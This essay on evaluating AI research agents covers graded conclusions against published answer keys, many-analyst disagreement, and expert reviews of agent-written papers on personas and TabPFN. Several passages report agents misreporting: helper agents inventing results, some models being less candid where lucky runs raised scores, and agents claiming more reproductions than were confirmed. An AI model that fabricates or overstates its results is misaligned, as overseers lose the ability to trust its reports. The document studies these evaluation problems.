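An agent can run a sound experiment, reach a true conclusion and still lose marks because the source paper lacks that conclusion or contradicts it. The authors may not have looked for what the agent found. The agent may have tested a newer model that behaves differently, as GPT-5.2 does when the position of the relevant passage in a long input is varied. The published finding may be wrong, or true only under the paper's settings, as with the effect of LoRA rank on subliminal learning.

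Grading a method by its performance mostly avoids this problem, since any method that scores higher earns credit. But grading a finding means comparing it with the published one, and when the two differ, the comparison alone cannot show which is false, or whether both are true under different conditions.

### Unmatched claims in FIRE-Bench

Wang and colleagues recognise that their scoring could penalise valid discoveries. To estimate how often this happens, they sorted the agents' unmatched claims into four classes. A contradictory claim conflicts with the published finding, and an unrelated claim does not address the research question. An overgeneralised claim goes further than the evidence allows. An alternative claim is a plausible answer that the original results do not support. The table shows each class as a percentage of an agent's unmatched claims.

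| Agent | Contradictory | Unrelated | Overgeneralised | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, o4-mini | 42.0 | 47.7 | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 66.7 | 28.3 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70.9 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 65.5 | 10.9 | 12.7 | 10.9 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that valid alternatives are rare and that most unmatched claims are failures of reasoning or relevance. About 48% of Claude Code's claims were unmatched, and valid alternatives made up roughly 5% of all its claims. If so, counting them all as correct would have only a small effect, raising its precision from 52% to about 57%.

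However, the percentages seem to come from small numbers of claims. They fit totals of 88, 60, 86 and 55 unmatched claims, or 289 in all, of which 22 would be alternatives. Claude Code's share would then be 6 out of 55, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 22%.

A more serious weakness is that nobody checked whether the unmatched claims were true. A language model sorted them using the source paper and the log of the agent's work, and the authors reviewed its verdicts. The model was told that the published finding was "the correct conclusion found by human researchers" and was asked what error had led the agent to a different one. A model with those instructions is unlikely to decide that the agent was right and the paper was wrong.

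None of the four classes can record that verdict either, so a true claim that conflicts with the paper belongs under "contradictory", the largest class for three of the four agents. The definition of "alternative" also varies. The model's instructions, for example, limit it to cases where the agent used a different approach from the paper's. If an agent followed the paper's approach and noticed something extra, its claim would not qualify, and the model might have put it under "unrelated".

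In the racial-bias task, an agent that finds no reliable difference contradicts the source paper, but both could be right if the agent used other prompts or a later version of GPT-3.5. The agent's only mistake would then be not stating which prompts and model version it tested.

About 31% of Claude Code's claims contradicted the published findings. If a fifth of these were true of the models and prompts it tested, valid but unmatched claims would make up 11% to 12% of its output, more than twice the estimate from the "alternative" class alone. Most of the contradictions are probably still mistakes, because some of the agents' experiments were small. To check, someone could draw 50 of these claims at random and repeat each comparison with more data on the same version of the model. Any claim that held up would deserve credit as a finding about the model and prompts tested.

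### Errors in the answer key

Peer review and awards do not guarantee that a published finding is right. *Position* (2025), which argues that machine learning conferences should have a separate track for refutations and critiques, lists prominent papers that other researchers have publicly contested. One is *Privacy for Free*, which won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML 2022. It claimed that dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a much smaller artificial one, helps protect the privacy of people in the data. Carlini, Feldman and Nasr replied the same year that the experiments gave no statistically significant evidence of improvement over a simple baseline. An agent that reached the same conclusion as Carlini, Feldman and Nasr would have scored close to zero on a rediscovery test that used *Privacy for Free* as its answer key.

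In the summer of 2026, a much larger check, a 19-day challenge, aimed to reproduce the major claims of every paper at that year's ICML (Hugging Face, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, a guide for coding agents). *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 Papers from ICML* (Abid, 2026) reports that 1,221 participants using coding agents examined 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims. An automated judge confirmed at least one claim in 51% of the papers and found 266 papers (12%) fully reproduced. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim turned out to be false or open to dispute.

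There were about 16 claims per paper, and a single minor one could put a paper in that 23%, so the figure is not the rate at which main findings are wrong. Some participants also lacked the original code or data, or could test a claim only on a small scale. But the organisers rechecked every alleged falsification, as Salunkhe and colleagues point out, so carelessness by the participants' agents is unlikely to explain most of them.

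Salunkhe and colleagues had the same difficulty in their own replication test. In 76 of the 400 runs, slightly more than the 73 that succeeded, the agent followed the paper's procedure faithfully but got a number outside the accepted range. The agent may have made a subtle mistake, the number may vary with the hardware and the random seed, or the paper may be wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues could not separate these causes without having people reproduce the same papers. For seven papers, the released model's documentation or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper's text.

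An agent's own opinion of whether it succeeded is little help in such cases. In the replication test, agents said they had reproduced the result in 128 runs, but the grader confirmed only 73 successes. Some agents were too pessimistic. The strongest claimed 19 successes, but the grader found 27.

When an agent and a paper disagree, the chance that the paper is wrong depends on how accurate the agent is. Suppose 10% of published yes-or-no findings are wrong and the agent's errors are independent of the papers' errors.

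| How often the agent is right | Share of disagreements in which the agent is right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 68% |

Even a perfect agent would score only 90% against this answer key. Treating every disagreement with the key as the agent's error is a good approximation for an agent that is right half the time, but for one that is right 95% of the time, it would be wrong for two out of three disagreements. The same source papers could therefore work well for testing the agents of 2025 and badly for testing much stronger ones.

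### How often competent researchers disagree

Experts can also reach different conclusions without anyone making an obvious mistake. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 research teams the same records of football players and referees and asked whether players with darker skin are more likely to receive red cards. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction and nine did not. Two teams picked at random would have agreed on this point only 56% of the time.

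The teams' estimates of the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a red card for darker-skinned and lighter-skinned players, ranged from 0.89 to 2.93. The lowest value means slightly lower odds for darker-skinned players, and the highest means nearly three times the odds. The teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position. Neither their expertise nor their prior beliefs explained much of the variation in the estimates.

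In *Variability in the Analysis of a Single Neuroimaging Dataset by Many Teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020), seventy teams used the same brain scans to test nine hypotheses, and no two analysed them in the same way. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority about a hypothesis, so the average team would have scored 80% if graded against the majority's conclusions.

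Disagreement should be less common in machine learning, because experiments are easier to control than football matches and a researcher can usually collect more data. But the teams in these two studies all started from the same data, while a FIRE-Bench agent writes its own prompts and produces its own data, which gives it more ways to differ from the source paper.

The ICML challenge provides some evidence from machine learning itself. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, or 11% of those examined. The rate must be higher among papers that more than one team attempted, since a conflict requires at least two teams. However, the teams relied on coding agents, so some conflicts probably came from failed experiments rather than differences in expert judgment.

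Wang and colleagues report no scores for human teams working from the same starting points as their agents, which makes the agents' scores harder to interpret. Claude Code scored 46.7 out of 100. If competent human teams averaged 60 because they also chose different designs and noticed different things from those in the published papers, much of Claude Code's apparent shortfall would be due to the test. Testing two or three human teams on a handful of tasks would be enough for a rough estimate of the human average.

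### Expert ratings of Station's other proposals

A true answer can still be worthless. Du and Chung give the example of a list of every parameter and computation in one part of a neural network. The list would be accurate, but researchers want an explanation of how that part does its job. So a grader who wants to credit unexpected findings has to judge their value as well as their truth.

The planning-paper author made this kind of judgment when giving 18 of Station's 24 other proposals a 1 or 2 out of 5. The author thought these proposals would reveal little about the main question even if the agents carried them out successfully. The agents' Supervisor would have filtered out few such ideas, because its instructions were to approve almost any first proposal that was complete and relevant.

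The ratings suggest that Station's score on the planning task does not leave out many important discoveries. They are weaker evidence about the agents' taste in research, because the author rated plans, and a dull plan sometimes leads to an interesting result. Du and Chung also report no ratings of human proposals, so it is unclear how a doctoral student's first 24 ideas would have been rated.

With only one rater, the low scores could reflect the agents' poor judgment or the rater's own preferences. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the variation in review scores was subjective in the NeurIPS experiments with two committees. Three or four raters from other research groups could show whether others share the low opinion. Chung worked on both Station and the planning paper, but this probably did not lower the scores, since a rater who wanted Station to look good would have scored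 generously.

### Two questions for a shadow evaluation

In the two shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the researchers who wrote the unpublished source papers reviewed the agent's entire paper as they would a conference submission, so an unexpected result could earn credit if they found it convincing.

The first source paper, which Kirgis and colleagues call Personas, concerned stable patterns in a language model's behaviour, such as cheerfulness or caution. The agent had to find out whether such a persona can be broken down into separate traits, and whether each trait can be controlled by changing the model's parameters. The usual alternative is activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs without changing its parameters. The agent also had to show whether the traits are independent and test how they affect some behaviour it had not trained directly.

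The second source paper was about TabPFN, a model that reads labelled rows of a table and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. If the new rows differ from the labelled ones, its accuracy can drop without anyone noticing. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls but not when the data changes harmlessly. The alarm had to work without the correct labels for the new rows and exploit something specific to this type of model.

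The authors wrote these questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets they thought sufficient. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 for language model calls and separate credits for graphics processors. It could also have its drafts reviewed by three outside AI tools or by a separate agent that saw only the finished document.

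Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times. They fixed a fault in OpenClaw that crashed the agent's sessions, asked for a more readable version of each paper, and extended the five-day deadline by a day after both agents had handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject".

### Two rejections

The authors rejected both papers.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
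| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked five traits by hand, and the results did not carry over when it expanded the set to ten. It measured each trait mostly by counting words from a list associated with that trait. Since it had trained the model on text typical of the trait, the model could score well just by picking up the vocabulary.

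The TabPFN agent tried several signals from inside the model and found none that improved on methods that ignore them. It then proposed a simpler alarm based on the confidence of the model's predictions. The alarm beat two established detectors on artificial data, but on real data its score fell from 0.76 to 0.60, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, recognised the alarm as either an existing method or part of another one.

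The agents did much better at engineering. They reviewed the literature, used hundreds of hours of processor time, and repaired almost every technical fault without help. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators, and most of those who answered the question expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%.

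Kirgis and colleagues also found no significant cheating in the logs. Both agents dropped attractive early claims when they found evidence against them. Their helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case before the final draft. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were less candid in InnovationEval, where lucky runs raised their scores.

### Five failure modes

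Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs to find out why such capable engineers produced such weak papers. They describe five recurring failures.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgment of what is publishable | Broad conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked data |
| Uncreative responses to flaws in the design | Adding caveats when reviewers questioned the method |
| Little backtracking | Dropping the most ambitious aims within ten hours and never starting afresh |
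| Poor awareness of resources | Leaving more than half of the $3,000 unspent |
| Drift from instructions | Exceeding the page limit and cutting the exploration period short |

The first three failures reinforced each other. Each agent began with its most ambitious idea, tested it on too little data, and dropped it when the test failed. It then did the same with a less interesting idea, so it tended to end up with its weakest one. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It spent most of the remaining time refining a paper about why the approaches had failed.

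The reviews did not change the direction of the agents' work. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the points that the human experts later made. But it mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents treated them alike. They narrowed their claims until the evidence supported them, but did not run the larger experiment that might have made the paper interesting. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

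A negative result is useful only if the experiment could have found a positive one. Both agents reported negative results from experiments that were probably too small to detect an effect. A grader who credited every honest, well-documented negative result would have rewarded them for giving up early.

### The repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol

The failures might have come from Opus 4.8 or from OpenClaw, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Whenever the agent stopped early, a loop restarted it with a new review of its draft.

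GPT-5.6 Sol managed its budget differently but no better. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours still available. Most of the money went on trying out hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate solution. Its experiments were again too small, and it reported a negative finding. The draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The model did find and use a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the Opus 4.8 runs had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

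The repeat makes it less likely that one faulty scaffold caused the failures. But it covered only one of the two questions, and Kirgis and colleagues do not report that the TabPFN authors reviewed it. They also could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's abilities in AI research and development.

### Expertise and attachment

An author who has spent months on a question can recognise a valid result that is not in any answer key. Nguyen agreed from his own experience that the TabPFN agent's internal signals do not work, but he called the agent's further conclusion that no internal signal could work "a huge leap". If the source paper presents a working detector, a judge model that only compared conclusions would probably have marked the agent's entire result as a contradiction.

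Africa also gave credit for an unexpected result. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in many other situations. The agent trained models on the style of such answers without the harmful content, and the misbehaviour did not appear. Africa knew of no public paper with this result and listed it among the strengths, though he still recommended rejection. A score based on a fixed list of findings might have given the result no credit.

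The same experience may also make authors attached to their own approach. Africa added in a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which was partly to create a set of traits that developers could use to train future personas. The agent could hardly have known this, since this goal was not part of the question. Africa said he would leave the comment out of a real review, but his disappointment could still have influenced his scores.

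The authors' expectations also shaped the questions. The background notes for the Personas agent described activation steering as flawed. The agent then found that, in a fair comparison, changing the model's parameters worked no better than steering. Africa counted this against the paper because it left the purpose of the method unclear. But the result, if correct, is informative, though unwelcome to researchers who have built a project on changing parameters. Similarly, the TabPFN agent had to deliver an alarm that depended on the special features of models like TabPFN. If those features do not help, the most accurate answer would have failed the assignment. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the agents could not abstain from producing a paper.

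Even so, the reviewers' attachment to the source papers is unlikely to explain the two rejections. Their main complaints were about weak evidence and unclear writing, which would count against any paper. AI reviewers with no stake in the source papers made several of the same complaints, including that the traits were hand-picked and that a seventh signal might work even though six had failed. Even if attachment had lowered each score by a full point, the scores without it would have been 3 and 2, still a borderline reject and a reject.

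For a paper closer to the threshold, a single point could decide the outcome. Each paper also had only one set of scores, so we don't know how much two experts would have differed. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they are co-authors of the study by Kirgis and colleagues. Stephan Rabanser, a co-author of the TabPFN paper, also belongs to the core team that designed the evaluation. Some members of that team disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team invites other experts to judge the work it has released.

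Kirgis and colleagues mention a similar project with different graders. In *Real Science Is Harder than Benchmarks* (Ahmed et al., 2026), specialised agent systems wrote full research papers in the natural sciences, and experts in each field compared these with a published original. The experts had not written the originals, so they had less reason to defend them, but they would also know less about what the original researchers had tried and abandoned. Using published studies also brings back the risk of contamination.

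Designers could combine the two approaches by keeping the source paper unpublished and adding a second grader from outside the authors' group. The outside grader would first review the agent's paper without seeing the original, and judge only whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The authors would then judge how much the work adds to what they know. If an author rejected a conclusion that the outside grader found convincing, a larger repeat of the agent's experiment could settle the disagreement.
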